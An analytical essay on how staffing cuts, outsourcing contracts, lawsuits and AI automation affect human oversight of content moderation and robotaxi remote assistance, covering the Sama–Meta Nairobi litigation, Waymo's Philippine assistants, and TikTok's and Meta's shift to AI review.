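Organisations usually replace the experts they lose with people who learned the work in junior posts. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’*, Tate and Yang, of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, warn that companies are now overloading the experts and cutting the junior posts at the same time. They draw on an industry panel they held in 2026 and on conversations with organisations. A senior manager at a multinational told them of a goal to cut the company's engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

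In their account, the person who drafted a report or prototype used to do about 80% of the work and an expert reviewer did the other 20%, but AI has reversed these proportions. This can overwhelm reviewers even if each report takes no longer to review. Suppose drafting used to take eight hours and review took two. If drafting now takes half an hour and review still takes two hours, review makes up 80% of the work, and one person can send the reviewer 16 times as many drafts.

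Tate and Yang report burnout and high turnover among the experts. When one resigns, the replacement may be a junior colleague who is more willing to trust the AI and approve its work quickly. The remaining experts then have to catch more errors, which may drive more of them to leave. Their commentary draws on a panel and some conversations, so it cannot establish how common this cycle is, but a company could easily check for each step internally.

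The shortage of experts appears long after the decision that causes it. Suppose an industry has 1,000 expert reviewers who each stay for 20 years, so 50 leave every year and 50 newly trained people replace them. Training lasts five years. If employers halve their intake of trainees, the number of experts stays at 1,000 for five years, because people already in training continue to qualify. It then falls by 25 a year, reaching 875 ten years after the cut. If employers restore the old intake at that point, the number still falls to 750 before it stabilises, because the new trainees also take five years to qualify.

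For the first five years, the employers see only the savings. Any one of them can also avoid the problem by hiring experts trained by others, as long as enough employers keep training them. The danger is greatest in fields such as medicine and engineering, where people need years to become experts. A moderation team whose recruits need six months of training can recover much sooner, if it still has people to teach them.

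Trainees also need suitable work to learn from. *Ontological deskilling*, a 2026 paper on medical expertise, describes a concern in the literature that trainees who hand tasks to AI lose chances to repeat them and have their mistakes corrected. Triage may have a similar effect on reviewers. If software decides all the simple cases, new reviewers start with difficult ones. This saves the company time, but its current experts learned on the simple cases.

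### Whether AI can make up for lost experience

AI may shorten training. A good assistant that explains the rules and lets recruits practise on thousands of past decisions might make them competent in two months instead of six. With 60% annual turnover, this would cut the share of novices from 30% to 10%, a bigger improvement than most employers could achieve by persuading people to stay.

Some evidence from colonoscopy suggests that AI helps beginners most. In the Norwegian trial, inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, compared with 31.9% before, while experienced doctors gained nothing. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, a study at a single hospital, found a larger difference among a small group of trainees, who detected adenomas in 51.5% of examinations with AI and 27.2% without.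 The same study compared doctors with low and high detection rates, with only two doctors in each group, and the low group gained almost nothing from AI (20% with it and 19.3% without). The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it gives little help to a doctor who does not inspect the bowel thoroughly.

The inexperienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did better with AI, but they showed no clear lasting improvement once the researchers took it away. Their rate then fell to 36.3%. This was still above the 31.9% they had before using AI, but their patients in the last stage were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, both of which make polyps more likely. After adjustment for such differences, the doctors did about as well as they had before using AI. Several of them did fewer than 30 examinations in that stage, so the trial could have missed a modest improvement. The software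 was built to find polyps, and a program designed to teach might do better.

In many jobs, it may not matter whether people keep their skills. Few accountants need to add long columns of figures by hand, and a company has no reason to preserve a skill that a reliable machine has replaced. A beginner who can perform like an expert by using AI may be all that an employer needs, as long as the AI is available.

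Oversight is harder to treat this way, because the reviewer's job is to catch the AI's mistakes. A recruit who learned the work from the same system may have learned its mistakes as correct answers, and an assistant that cannot detect an error will not help the recruit see it. Reviewers can still do without some skills. A moderator may no longer need to memorise a rulebook that software can search, but does need to recognise when the software has applied the wrong rule.

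An employer can find out which skills its reviewers still need by collecting past cases in which the AI was wrong and experts later established the right answer. It can then show these cases, with the AI's wrong answer on the screen, to recruits who trained with AI and to veterans. If the recruits catch as many of the errors as the veterans do, the shorter training works and turnover matters less than the approximation implies. The employer needs to run this test while it still has veterans.

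## Outsourcing and labour disputes

The end of a vendor's contract can remove a whole team within weeks, including everyone who could have trained their replacements, whereas resignations usually thin a team one person at a time. An estimated 100,000 people worldwide work for vendors that moderate content for companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok (Hellerstein, 2023, *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*).

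### What passes from platform to reviewer

The platform writes the content rules, supplies the review software and decides which cases to send to the vendor. The vendor hires, pays and supervises the moderators, and sets their hours. Moderators who spend all day applying Meta's rules on Meta's software may therefore be employed by another company.

Targets affect how moderators review cases. Hellerstein reports that one moderator at Sama, an American vendor with a large office in Nairobi, had 60 to 70 seconds for each decision in an eight-hour shift. At 65 seconds each, that is 443 cases a shift, and a difficult case that takes five minutes uses up the time for four or five others. For *My two years reporting on Big Tech’s hidden scandal* (2025), TBIJ, a British investigative newsroom, interviewed about 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. Virtually all moderators' pay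 varied with their performance against targets, and bonuses could make up as much as a quarter of their total pay. Many thought their targets were attainable, while others thought them unsustainable. Any reviewer paid this way can lose money by slowing down for a difficult case, even if the platform would prefer a careful decision.

Moderators' base pay is low. In ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*, some of Sama's former moderators in Nairobi said they had earned 60,000 Kenyan shillings ($414) a month. TBIJ reports that moderators of Meta's content in Ghana earn a base wage of £65 a month. Meta told TBIJ that it requires its vendors to pay moderators fairly.

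Vendors also tend to offer short contracts. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2026) found 17 large firms doing moderation and other data work in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. The 81 workers it surveyed described short-term contracts, routine overwork and wages below national averages. Five of the paper's eight authors are officers of the African Content Moderators Union, which helped design the questions to suit its campaign, so the survey is better evidence of the union's concerns than of average conditions. Short contracts matter for oversight because a vendor can lose an experienced team just by letting the contracts run out.

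Confidentiality agreements make such losses harder to notice. A moderator may be the only person outside management who knows that nobody on the night shift reads a particular language. TBIJ reports that many of these agreements threaten harsh penalties for workers who speak out, so a regulator or journalist may never hear about the gap.

Finally, the client can usually take its business elsewhere. Mark Graham, who directs the labour research project Fairwork, told the same newsroom that it is "very easy to move these jobs from one place to another". But a company that moves jobs to another country still has to find people there who read the right languages and know the rules.

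### How one contract came to cover a region

Meta hired Sama to set up its first content review centre in sub-Saharan Africa, according to Nothias in *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*. The Nairobi centre did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. It had 260 moderators in 2023, NTV Kenya reported in *Court holds Meta the “true employer” of 260 moderators*. If all of them worked a full shift at 65 seconds a case, they could decide about 115,000 cases a day. The real number was lower because people take breaks and days off, but this one contract evidently covered a great deal of moderation.

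Concentrating the work in one building let supervisors move staff between queues, and because Sama recruited from several African countries, the centre could handle languages that few Kenyans read. But all of those languages depended on one contract. If Meta or Sama ended it, even a language with six moderators, enough to keep one seat occupied around the clock, would lose all six.

Review then stops if building a new team takes longer than the notice period. In the earlier example, a company needed three months to hire a moderator for a minor language and three more to train one. With three months' notice, a successor that starts from nothing would leave the language without competent reviewers for three months. The service will probably deteriorate before the notice period ends, because people who know they are losing their jobs look for others. If 15% of the remaining team leaves each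 month, 61% of the original team is left after three months.

The quickest remedy is for the new vendor to hire the old vendor's staff. They already know the rules and the software, so they may need only new accounts and a new office. A ban on hiring them would therefore harm oversight as well as the workers. Sama's moderators later alleged such a ban.

Delay can also make rehiring impossible. Nothias reports that the closure left many of Sama's moderators without work permits. If an Ethiopian moderator has to leave Kenya, a successor vendor in Nairobi cannot replace their scarce language skills by advertising locally.

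Splitting the work between two vendors gives partial protection. If each employs three of the six moderators for a language, losing one vendor leaves three people who can train newcomers and who together provide 90 productive hours a week, enough to cover 54% of the 168 hours. But if the platform decides to leave the country, perhaps because of a lawsuit, it may end both contracts at once, which would be a common-cause failure.

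### The lawsuits over the Nairobi layoffs

The dispute began before the layoffs, in May 2022, when Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook content at Sama, sued Sama and Meta in Kenya. He alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support and union-busting. A month later, lawyers for the two companies asked the court to stop him from speaking to the press, arguing that his comments could prejudice the case.

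Meta also argued that the court had no power over it, because its companies were incorporated in the United States and Ireland. On 6 February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri refused to remove Meta from the case.

By then the Nairobi centre was closing. Accounts differ on who ended the arrangement. Nothias writes that Meta decided in January 2023 to close the centre. DW's *Kenya*, a report by the German public broadcaster, states that Sama withdrew from content moderation for what it called economic reasons. The dismissed moderators believe they lost their jobs because they had tried to form a union and complained about conditions. Either company could remove the entire team, so it made little difference to the people whose posts the moderators reviewed which one had ended the arrangement.

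The moderators alleged that Sama issued a blanket redundancy notice on 10 March 2023. A week later, 43 of them sued Meta, Sama and Majorel, a Luxembourg-based vendor that was due to take over the work. They claimed that the layoffs were unlawful and that Majorel would not consider them for the same jobs.

The court responded with an emergency order that barred Meta and Sama from dismissing the moderators before a hearing on 28 March and barred Meta from switching to Majorel, according to Citizen Digital's *Kenyan court bars Meta from sacking content moderators, engaging new partner*. The Standard's *Court stops mass layoff of Facebook moderators* quotes broader wording that covered replacements hired through "any other agent" or partner.

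The two parts of that order preserved review only if the existing moderators kept working. If a vendor stops assigning cases and its client is barred from hiring anyone else to review them, the queue can grow even though everyone is complying with the order. The court was deciding an employment dispute, and protecting the moderators' jobs was a reasonable aim. Keeping Facebook's review running is a separate matter that a contract would normally have to settle in advance.

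By June the number of claimants had grown to 184. On 2 June 2023 Justice Byram Ongaya held that Meta was the moderators' "true employer", partly because they used its proprietary software. Foxglove (2023), a British campaign group that supports the moderators, reports that the judge also found no justification for the redundancies and ordered Meta and Sama to keep the jobs in place, with pay, until a full hearing. Capital FM's *Court suspends mass layoff of Facebook moderators* reports that the judge extended contracts that were about to lapse, told Majorel not to blacklist the moderators, and ordered Meta to provide them with medical and psychological care. Meta maintained that it did not employ the moderators and had no official presence in Kenya.

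These interim orders did not finally decide whether Meta was the employer. Kenya Law's record of *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) carries a notice that another court later reviewed the ruling. On 20 September 2024, the Court of Appeal gave judgment on three appeals against the ruling (Kenya Law, 2024).

The parties entered mediation in August 2023, but it collapsed on 16 October, and the moderators' lawyers accused Meta of stalling. In December the court refused the moderators' request to hold Meta in contempt but gave their lawyers 45 days to amend it. Meta's objection that Kenyan courts could not hear the claims failed on appeal in September 2024, both in Motaung's case and in the dismissed moderators' case.

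The litigation was still at a preliminary stage in 2026. The court postponed rulings due on 12 February, according to Capital FM's *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026). Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports that in April the court refused Sama's request to dismiss Motaung's amended claim, and ordered a Meta director and several witnesses for Sama and the occupational safety authorities to appear for cross-examination. By then the combined cases had 187 petitioners, who were still waiting for a main hearing date more than three years after the redundancy notice.

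Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that another 30 former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings from Meta and Sama. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that in November 2026 The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, called for compensation, investigations into the companies and tighter regulation of outsourcing.

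### Who reviewed the posts in the meantime

Meta eventually found other reviewers. DW reports that Majorel later received the contract for African moderation. According to TBIJ, Meta moved the work to Ghana after the Kenyan lawsuits, and the TBIJ reporter considers conditions there even worse.

No public source establishes who reviewed posts in the affected languages between the layoffs and the start of a working replacement, how long any gap in review lasted, or whether it differed between languages. Some of Sama's moderators may have kept reviewing posts while the court orders applied. Majorel may have started on part of the work, or Meta may have sent cases to other sites or left more decisions to software. Some posts may have waited longer for review.

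The June order required the companies to keep paying the moderators, but it does not settle whether human review continued, because moderators could be on the payroll without reviewing anything, as in March 2020. A weekly count of human decisions in each language, together with the age of the oldest waiting case, would be evidence of continuous review. EU law requires staffing reports, but these cover the EU's official languages, which do not include Ethiopia's.

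A third Kenyan lawsuit suggests the harm that a gap in moderation could cause. Two Ethiopian researchers and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan human rights group, sued Meta in December 2022, alleging that Facebook had amplified hateful posts during Ethiopia's civil war and then removed them too slowly or not at all. Among other things, they want Meta to employ enough moderators with the necessary language skills and cultural knowledge. In April 2025 the High Court rejected Meta's argument that the court lacked jurisdiction.

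This lawsuit cannot show that the Nairobi layoffs caused harm, because the claimants filed it before the centre closed. If their allegations are true, review was already insufficient in some languages when Sama's team was at full size, and a replacement team of the same size would not have provided adequate cover either.

On 16 April 2026, Sama's Nairobi office issued a redundancy notice for 1,108 employees after Meta ended a major contract, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried to keep the work, and Annepeace Alwala, one of its vice presidents, described such changes as standard in an industry where "client programs evolve". The layoffs show how many jobs at a vendor can depend on one client's decision. A vendor that has just lost such a large contract also has less money to keep idle staff for its other clients.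 The announcement did not describe the discontinued work as moderation, so it isn't evidence that Meta lost 1,108 reviewers.

### Waymo's assistants in the Philippines

Robotaxi companies must also decide where their remote assistants work and who employs them. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey examined seven companies and found that only Waymo used assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, where the company requires them to have a local driver's licence but not an American one.

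Markey's office argues that assistants should generally hold an American licence, because they influence how cars behave on American roads, where the rules almost certainly differ from those in their home country. Waymo replied to the senator that its Philippine assistants have clean driving records, speak good English and receive training on local road rules. It added that they only advise the car, which can reject their suggestions. A licence is an imperfect measure of competence in this job, and a good certification test on American traffic law might be a better one. But outsiders can check a licence more easily than the results of tests Waymo runs itself.

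Markey's office also objects to the longer communication delay. A signal takes about 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and the Philippines, compared with 150 for the American sites. This adds about a fifth of a second to a round trip, while a complete answer takes several seconds on average, mainly because a person has to look at the scene and decide. The extra delay should rarely matter for advice to a stationary car.

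The companies' assurance that a car will ignore bad advice is weaker. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. This account does not establish where the assistant worked or which licence they held, so the incident is evidence against the assurance but not against overseas staff in particular.

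Waymo defends its arrangement partly on staffing grounds. Its four sites, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities, can take over one another's work, and a storm or power cut in Arizona will not affect the others. When it is 2 a.m. in Phoenix, it is 5 p.m. in the Philippines, so Waymo can cover the American night with people working in the afternoon.

This redundancy protects Waymo better against losing a building than against losing a vendor contract. Waymo oversees its Philippine assistants through vendors, but has not published how many it uses, whether each site has its own, or how much notice each must give. If one vendor supplied both Philippine cities, the end of its contract would remove about 35 of the 70 assistants on duty. The other 35 would each have to cover about 86 of the 3,000 cars, and could keep up only if the average car needed attention less than 1.2% of the time.

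A change in American law could have the same effect without a dispute. If Congress required every assistant to hold an American licence, most of the Philippine staff might become unqualified on the day the rule took effect, even if they worked for several different vendors. Waymo would need a long transition period or enough trained replacements in the United States.

The four sites also cannot fully replace one another. Waymo assigns collisions, contact with the police and other complicated events to its Event Response Team, which works only in the United States. If both American sites stopped working, the Philippine sites could take over routine questions but not this team's work. Waymo therefore has at most two sites for complicated events, and one strike or management decision could affect both.

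Whether 35 assistants would be enough depends on how often cars request help, which all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo considers its request rate a trade secret and says that the car resolves most requests before anyone answers. That may be true on ordinary days, but Waymo also refused to publish its fallback procedures, so outsiders who count its sites still cannot calculate what would happen if it lost two of them. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, examining training, daily operations and whether assistants were advising the cars rather than driving them. Such an audit could find that the assistants were excellent without testing how Waymo would cope if their employer lost its contract.

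### Strikes and dismissals

Reviewers can also interrupt oversight deliberately by going on strike, which makes many of them absent at the same time. If the earlier team of 33, which receives 600 flags an hour, stopped work for 24 hours with nobody to replace it, 14,400 cases would pile up. After the strike, the full team could clear only 60 more cases an hour than arrive, so catching up would take ten days.

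A mass dismissal may cause the same backlog on its first day as a strike, but strikers usually come back and know how to do the job, while dismissed workers do not return. A strike may also come with a warning, which gives the platform time to reduce the flow of new cases or bring in qualified staff. Zoox makes fewer robotaxis available when its assistants are too busy, and this would work just as well during a strike.

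Some protests are about the quality of oversight itself. Pidoux and colleagues mention a blackout by volunteer moderators on Reddit, who objected to policy changes that made it harder to moderate effectively. Because the moderators were unpaid, the company could not simply end a contract and hire another vendor's staff on the same terms.

In August 2025, TikTok announced plans to lay off hundreds of its moderators in London, and some of those who lost their jobs are contesting the cuts (Elton, 2026, *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*). Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that human moderators protect the public from what the software misses, including terrorist material and child sexual exploitation.

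TikTok responds that automation already does most of the moderation. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says its technology accounted for over 97% of them. If the share was exactly 97%, about 5.6 million videos were removed by other means, or about 62,000 a day. Because the percentage covers only removals, it also excludes flagged videos that moderators reviewed and kept, and harmful videos that nobody found. TikTok may well need fewer moderators than before, but the 97% figure cannot establish how many it needs.

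Former moderators have an interest in showing that their jobs mattered, and TikTok has an interest in showing that it can manage without them. Independent testing of a sample of videos, including some that the software took no action on, would be more useful than either side's account.

Disputes can also reveal staffing problems that a company would not otherwise disclose. Much of what is publicly known about the Nairobi centre, including the time allowed for each decision, comes from moderators who sued or spoke to reporters. In the Kenyan case, the court has ordered cross-examination on affidavits including one by Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, which the moderators say wrongly claims that Meta played no part in hiring or dismissing them. Questioning under oath could clarify who controlled staffing at the centre, which an ordinary software audit would not.

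The same disputes can make other workers less willing to speak up. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators in Kenya announced a drive to form a union across Africa. Several union officers who helped write the African survey say that vendors ended their contracts in retaliation for their advocacy. Two of them had worked for Sama and lost their jobs in the transfer to Majorel, shortly before their contracts were due to expire. Sama and Facebook have defended their employment practices, and the courts have not yet decided the Nairobi claims. But a moderator who believes that complaints lead to dismissal, even without proof, will be less likely to report that a shift is understaffed.

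Interiano, giving Aurora's own account, describes a policy of protecting remote assistants from retaliation when they report fatigue or other safety concerns. The company also offers them time off for fatigue. Assistants there work 12-hour shifts, and the value of these measures depends on whether tired assistants use them. If they do, Aurora can learn about an overloaded shift without waiting for a lawsuit.

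### Whether to employ reviewers directly

Outsourcing can provide cover that a single company would struggle to afford. Three platforms might each want someone who reads Amharic, an Ethiopian language, on duty at all hours, but have only enough work to occupy that person a quarter of the time. If they hired separately, they would need six people each, or 18 in total. A vendor serving all three could cover the same hours with six people, each busy 75% of the time, as long as the platforms agreed to share and each moderator learned three sets of rules. Majorel was already moderating for TikTok in Kenya when it was due to take over Facebook's work, and had over 22,000 employees in Africa.

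The saving comes with a larger shared risk, because if that vendor fails, three platforms lose their Amharic reviewers on the same day. A vendor with thousands of customer service agents may also have little spare capacity in Amharic, because those agents can help with a queue of Amharic videos only if they read the language and have learned the rules.

Critics argue that outsourcing mainly allows platforms to pay less and avoid responsibility. TBIJ describes the use of vendors as an "arm's-length set-up" that makes exploitation easier and accountability harder. In Kenya, Meta maintained that it did not employ the people who reviewed its content, which supports the point about accountability. A platform that employs its reviewers has its own record of every vacancy and can move an experienced reviewer to another queue without renegotiating a contract. When the pandemic began, Facebook moved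 its most sensitive review work from contractors to full-time employees.

Several robotaxi companies already employ their assistants directly. All of Tesla's are in-house employees at sites in Texas and California, with the Californian team serving as a backup. Aurora's are also employees, and are eligible for bonuses and company shares. Direct employment is therefore feasible for this kind of work, but it may be harder for a social media company that needs moderators in dozens of languages.

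Employing reviewers directly does not guarantee cover. TikTok's London layoffs affected its own staff. Where reviewers work is a separate decision that also affects cover. May Mobility, another of the companies that replied to Markey, employs a small team of assistants who all work at its Michigan headquarters, so a fire there could stop remote assistance. Waymo is less vulnerable to a fire but depends on vendors for half its assistants.

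The case against vendors is therefore strongest where one contract covers a whole language or region and nobody else can take over the work. Elsewhere, a platform could remove much of the risk by writing contracts that require a notice period longer than it takes to train a new team, pay both vendors during an overlap, and let the new vendor hire the old one's staff. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that vendors improve working conditions when clients demand it, so the platform probably has enough influence to get these terms.

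A three-month overlap with a second team of 260 people would cost $780,000 if each person cost $1,000 a month, including the office and supervisors. The monthly figure is invented, but Meta earned $62 billion in the year before TBIJ's article, so an overlap in Nairobi would have been a small expense for the company.

A platform can check its exposure before a dispute by listing, for each language, its reviewers' contracts, the notice each party must give, and the time needed to train a replacement team. If a single contract covers a language and its notice period is shorter than the training time, ending the contract will leave a gap in review unless the existing reviewers can move to the new vendor.

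## Replacing reviewers with AI

A company may also cut its review staff on purpose because it has decided that AI can do most of the work. If the AI does that work better, users benefit. But the remaining staff still have to find the AI's mistakes, hear appeals, and take over if the company has to switch the AI off. TikTok and Meta have both cut human review while expanding automation, and have published some figures on how well their AI performs.

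### TikTok's smaller European team

TikTok's count of moderators for the EU, which it publishes every six months under the Digital Services Act, fell by 41% in two years:

| Period | Moderators |
|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 6,287 |
| January–June 2024 | 6,354 |
| End of December 2024 | 5,807 |
| July–December 2025 | 3,674 |
| January–June 2026 | 3,738 |

The first two counts come from *TikTok rolls out more European content oversight but lacks Maltese and Irish* (Kroet, 2024). The others come from Social Media Today, a trade publication that summarises TikTok's reports. TikTok added 64 moderators in the first half of 2026, so the decline has at least paused. Meanwhile, its EU audience grew from 150 million to 189 million. TikTok had one moderator for every 24,000 EU users in 2024 and now has one for every 51,000.

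The counts may not be fully comparable. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, platforms' reports varied widely in format until new rules standardised them, and the first standardised reports appeared in February 2026. But Social Media Today reports that by the first half of 2025 TikTok already had 26% fewer moderators than in September 2023. If it had about 6,300 that September, some 4,650 remained, so roughly two thirds of the fall happened under the old format. A change in counting could explain some of the rest.

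TikTok's announcement *Digital Services Act* (2024) describes the moderators as people who "moderate EU language content", wherever they work. Layoffs in one city, such as those TikTok announced in London in August 2025, therefore can't be added to the fall in the EU count.

Software has taken over a growing share of removals. TikTok's automated systems removed 62% of the videos that broke its rules in 2023 and 80% in early 2024. In the first half of 2026 they made 94.1% of all removals without human review, according to Social Media Today. Moderators' work may not have shrunk as fast, because total removals rose. The remaining 20% in early 2024 would be 4.4 million of 22 million removals, while the remaining 5.9% in the first half of 2026 is 6.1 million of about 104 million. Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* notes that the company began counting removed comments in late 2025. The totals are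 therefore not directly comparable, and a comment usually takes less time to check than a video. Still, a company that cut moderators in proportion to the falling share of removals they handle could leave those who remain with more cases each.

### Meta's change of method

Meta announced in March 2026 that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on vendors. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names the consulting firm Accenture among the companies that had supplied moderators. Meta (2026) promised to deploy each system only after it had consistently performed better than existing methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as whether to report something to the police.

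In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that people used to handle at Meta, and that the company planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises that article, says the models took over the first half in 2025. 2026 is more likely, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company as only beginning to deploy the new systems.

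The 90% in the headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, refers to staff, but The Decoder's figure refers to requests, and only for some content. If the remaining requests are the difficult ones, they could take far more than 10% of the original working time.

Meta was also restructuring the whole company. In August, Reuters described internal plans called Project OT, for Organization Transformation, under which AI agents would take over much of the staff's daily work. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* reports that Meta confirmed it had considered cuts of up to 60% for certain teams. On 20 May, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. The night before, it had cancelled a second round planned for November. Meta declined to say which units the 60% scenarios covered, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed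 Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, so the figure does not measure cuts to content review.

In November, Meta employees told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" now ran content moderation. Some teams had lost half or two thirds of their staff, according to the Guardian sentence quoted in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026), so the worst-hit teams kept only a third. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) instead reports that some teams have half or two thirds of their former staff, but the direct quotation is better evidence. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

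### The case for replacement

Meta's main argument is that the AI is better at the job. The company told the Guardian that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. Improving on both measures at once is difficult, because a reviewer can usually find more violations by being stricter, but will then wrongly remove more posts.

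Meta reports much larger gains in some areas. Early versions of its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also found 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details that no review team had caught. In one case, the AI prevented an account theft after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and profile edits, each of which would look harmless to a person who saw it alone.

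AI also avoids many of the staffing failures described in earlier sections. Software can review Burmese posts at any hour, including over Christmas, without depending on a roster of six moderators or losing capacity when staff resign. Meta says its new systems work in the languages of 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, and can add capacity in any of them as needed. For people whose language had no moderator, even a mediocre automated reviewer could be an improvement.

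Replacement also protects the reviewers. Over half of the African moderators in the survey described earlier reported severe psychological distress, and when software removes a violent video on its own, no moderator has to watch it. Heer quotes the journalist Charles Arthur on the awkward position of critics, who object both when moderators are traumatised and when AI takes their jobs. A company that keeps people in this work only as a precaution should be able to explain what that achieves.

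### What the averages leave open

In the statement that Dupré quotes, Meta gives no breakdown by language, and an average improvement is compatible with a serious decline for some users. Suppose human reviewers are wrong in 10% of cases in every language. The AI is wrong in 8% of cases in the large languages, which make up 95% of the work, and in 22% of cases in the small ones. Its overall error rate is:

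(0.95 × 8%) + (0.05 × 22%) = 8.7%

In a hypothetical example, replacing human reviewers with AI reduces mistakes by 13% overall but more than doubles them for people who post in small languages. Meta employees told the Guardian that the real systems have particular trouble with nuance in languages other than English.

An AI's average score can also hide failures on rare kinds of content. If one kind of threat appears in 1 of every 10,000 posts, a random sample of 100,000 posts will contain about ten examples, and the AI could miss all ten without a visible effect on its average. To test it properly, specialists who know what to look for have to collect such cases deliberately.

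New events are even harder for a model because it has no past decisions to learn from. In August 2026 the EU told Meta and TikTok to strengthen monitoring and fact-checking after a false rumour that the border at Ceuta, Spain's territory in north Africa, was open. The Jakarta Post's *EU tells Meta, TikTok to boost monitoring, fact-checking* (2026) reports that online disinformation was believed to have played a large part in a deadly rush of tens of thousands of people into the territory. We don't know whether more moderators would have stopped the rumour. But a model can't determine from old examples whether a border is open today, so it needs current information from a source that someone has judged reliable.

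The significance of Meta's result also depends on which humans the AI outperformed. As an earlier section described, commercial moderators in India commonly had 15 to 20 seconds for each item. If Meta compared its AI with reviewers working at that pace, the result shows that AI outperforms hurried people, and a better-staffed team might have outperformed both. Meta could fairly reply that its alternative to AI is hurried review. That is a good reason to prefer the AI to the old arrangement, but a weak reason to believe that people have nothing to add.

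Human and software mistakes also spread differently. A moderator who misunderstands a slang word misjudges posts in one queue, and a colleague who reviews the appeal may understand it. If the same model makes the first decision and reviews the appeal, it may repeat nearly all of its mistakes. But engineers can correct a shared mistake everywhere at once, so the damage depends on how long it goes unnoticed. Facebook apparently made such a correction in 2020, when it restored hundreds of thousands of posts.

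Finally, a test result applies only to the model tested. The Decoder reports that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and recently told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Replacing the model is like replacing every reviewer on the same day, so earlier results don't guarantee how the new one will perform. The company has to repeat the tests, including those for small languages and rare cases, and needs people to run them.

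### What happened after the cuts

The measures TikTok chose to publish did not get worse as its number of moderators fell. TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports an accuracy rate of 99.2% for the first half of 2025, compared with 99.12% for the previous six months. TikTok also answered government orders in a median of three hours, down from six, even though it received more of them. For "trusted flaggers", organisations whose reports get priority under EU law, it cut the median response time by 20 hours. These results count in TikTok's favour, because an overloaded team would normally respond more slowly.

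TikTok removed about 27.8 million pieces of content in those six months, so an error rate of 0.8% would mean about 222,000 wrongful removals. The accuracy rate also doesn't measure how many harmful videos stayed online. EU law requires annual risk assessments and audits, but *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) points out that these documents don't address whether companies are keeping users safe.

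The evidence on Meta since the cuts comes mainly from its own tests and its employees' complaints. Employees say that the AI often removes harmless posts and that users now find it harder to get a mistake corrected. The employees may fear for their jobs, while Meta is defending a change that the Financial Times expects to save it billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that cost is the reason.

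Outside appeals offer a more independent check. Appeals Centre Europe is a body certified under EU law to settle disputes between users and platforms, though its decisions are not binding. Its staff look at the content and decide whether the platform followed its own rules. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. In the 2,907 cases where staff could review the content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time:

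| What the user challenged | Cases reviewed | Platform overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Content left up | about 2,160 | 63% |
| Content removed | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspended | fewer than 150 | 35% |

For posts that users had reported as hate speech and the platform had left up, the rate was 83% for TikTok, 74% for Instagram, 61% for Facebook and 58% for YouTube.

Platforms could have these overturn rates and still get most decisions right, because people rarely dispute a decision they agree with. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 1% of them wrong. If one in 20 people affected by a wrong decision complains to the Appeals Centre, the Centre receives 500 justified complaints. If one in 2,850 people affected by a correct decision also complains, it receives about 347 unjustified ones. It would then overturn 500 of 847 decisions, or 59%, even though the platform was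 right 99% of the time.

Just three groups that campaign against hatred or monitor it brought over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, nearly half of that category. They look for posts that break the rules, so a high rate is expected. Excluding the disputes over hate speech left up lowers the overall rate from 59% to 48%.

The Centre made another 7,378 decisions in users' favour by default because platforms had not supplied the content. Including them would raise the rate to 88%, but they involved no judgement about whether the platform was right. The Centre's first report, which covered November 2024 to August 2025, gave a rate of more than three quarters with default decisions included, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. Comparing that with the new 59%, which excludes them, would wrongly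 suggest that moderation had improved. The Centre has also added platforms and kinds of dispute since then. Its rates therefore can't show whether the staffing cuts made moderation decisions better or worse.

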